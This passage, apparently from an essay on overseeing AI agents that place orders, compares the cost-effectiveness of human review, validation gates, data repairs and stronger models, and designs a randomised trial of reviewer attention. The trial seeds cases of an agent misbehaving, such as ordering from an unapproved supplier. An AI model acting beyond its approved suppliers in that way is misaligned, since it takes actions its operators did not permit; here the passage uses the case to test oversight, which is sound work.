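*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a starting point for comparing ways to spend the money. Its method runs an agent on a set of cases, looks for the cheapest oversight policy that meets a reliability target, and then tests that policy on new cases. The researchers tried it with 16 agent systems on 750 audits of medical records. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, a company that sells data and AI services.

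GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases without help and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. Reaching a target of 76% required people to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. At $10 a review, choosing Sonnet 5 would save $960 per 1,000 cases. A company could extend this method to compare data repairs and gates as well.

For each type of defect, the company needs to estimate the number of cases, how often the agent escalates them and how often it goes wrong when it acts. It can find the number of cases by auditing a sample of records, and the agent's behaviour by injecting the same defect into test copies. It also needs the cost of a review and of an error. The loss from one type of defect is then

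cases × (share escalated × cost of a review + share acted on × share of those wrong × cost of an error)

In the earlier example, the agent escalated 90% of visible defects and 10% of plausible wrong values, and was wrong in 60% of the defective cases it acted on. If a review costs $10 and an error costs $40, a visible defect costs $11.40 on average and a plausible wrong value costs $22.60.

The next table applies these figures to 10,000 orders a day for 20 working days. The costs of the measures are invented. Each repair fixes 80% of the defects it targets. The gate stops 80% of plausible wrong values and 1% of clean orders. The stronger model escalates 97% of visible defects instead of 90% but cannot detect plausible wrong values.

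| Measure | Monthly cost | Monthly saving | Saving per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gate for plausible wrong values | $8,000 | $22,000 | $2.70 |
| Repair visible defects at source | $30,000 | $54,000 | $1.80 |
| Repair plausible wrong values at source | $60,000 | $72,000 | $1.20 |
| Stronger model | $10,000 | $6,000 | $0.60 |
| Review 500 more orders a day at random | $100,000 | $5,000 | $0.05 |

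Random review does badly because only 1.3% of the agent's orders are wrong. Even if reviewers caught every error they saw, it would pay for itself only if an error cost more than about $750. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors, so the true break-even cost is probably higher.

The ranking depends on how much an error costs. If an error costs $100 instead of $40, repairing plausible wrong values saves $2.90 per dollar spent, and repairing visible defects saves $2.40.

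The average return on a measure can also hide large differences within it. Suppose half of the visible defects come from three suppliers, and fixing those costs $5,000 of the $30,000. Fixing that half saves about $5.40 per dollar spent, while fixing the rest saves about $1.10. The company should fix the three suppliers' records before it pays for the gate, and the rest afterwards, if at all.

It should also recalculate after each purchase, because the savings from gates and repairs overlap. Once the gate is running, the monthly saving from repairing plausible wrong values falls from $72,000 to about $31,000, which is less than the repair costs.

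### A trial

These estimates leave out how cleaner data affect reviewers' attention, which only a trial with real reviewers can measure. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most work on oversight is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks.

A company with 60 suppliers could choose 30 at random, repair their records, and add dates and units. It would leave the other 30 suppliers' records unchanged and use the same agent for both groups. It would also randomly assign half of its reviewers to each group. Randomising individual orders would work less well, because one repaired record affects many orders and a reviewer's attention depends on the whole day's work.

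The company could then compare the two groups on:

- escalations per 1,000 orders and minutes per review
- the age of the oldest case in the queue
- how often reviewers override the agent
- the share of seeded errors that reviewers catch
- silent errors found in an audit

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends tracking most of these measures. Some seeded cases should contain bad data, and others should show an agent misbehaving with correct data, for example by ordering from a supplier the company has not approved. If reviewers in the repaired group catch more of the misbehaviour, that would support the claim that fewer routine alarms free up attention.

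The audit needs a reliable way to establish the correct values. *Agentic Data Cleaning Without a Clean Reference* (2026) treats its results on unmodified datasets as descriptive only, because nobody had established the correct values for them. Auditors should therefore check orders against outside evidence such as invoices, without knowing which group each order belongs to.

The company would need about 300 seeded cases per group, or 15 days at 20 a day, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the catch rate from 70% to 80%. Detecting a fall in silent errors from 1.3% to 0.4% of placed orders would take about 1,700 audited orders per group. At eight minutes each, the audits would take about 450 hours in total. Both samples should be larger in practice, because orders from the same supplier tend to share errors and some reviewers are more careful than others.

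In a second stage, the company could turn on the gate for half of the suppliers in each group, to see how much the repairs still add with the gate on. It could also assign fewer reviewers to some of the repaired suppliers, then feed in a batch of test orders with a changed unit and measure how long each team takes to notice the change.
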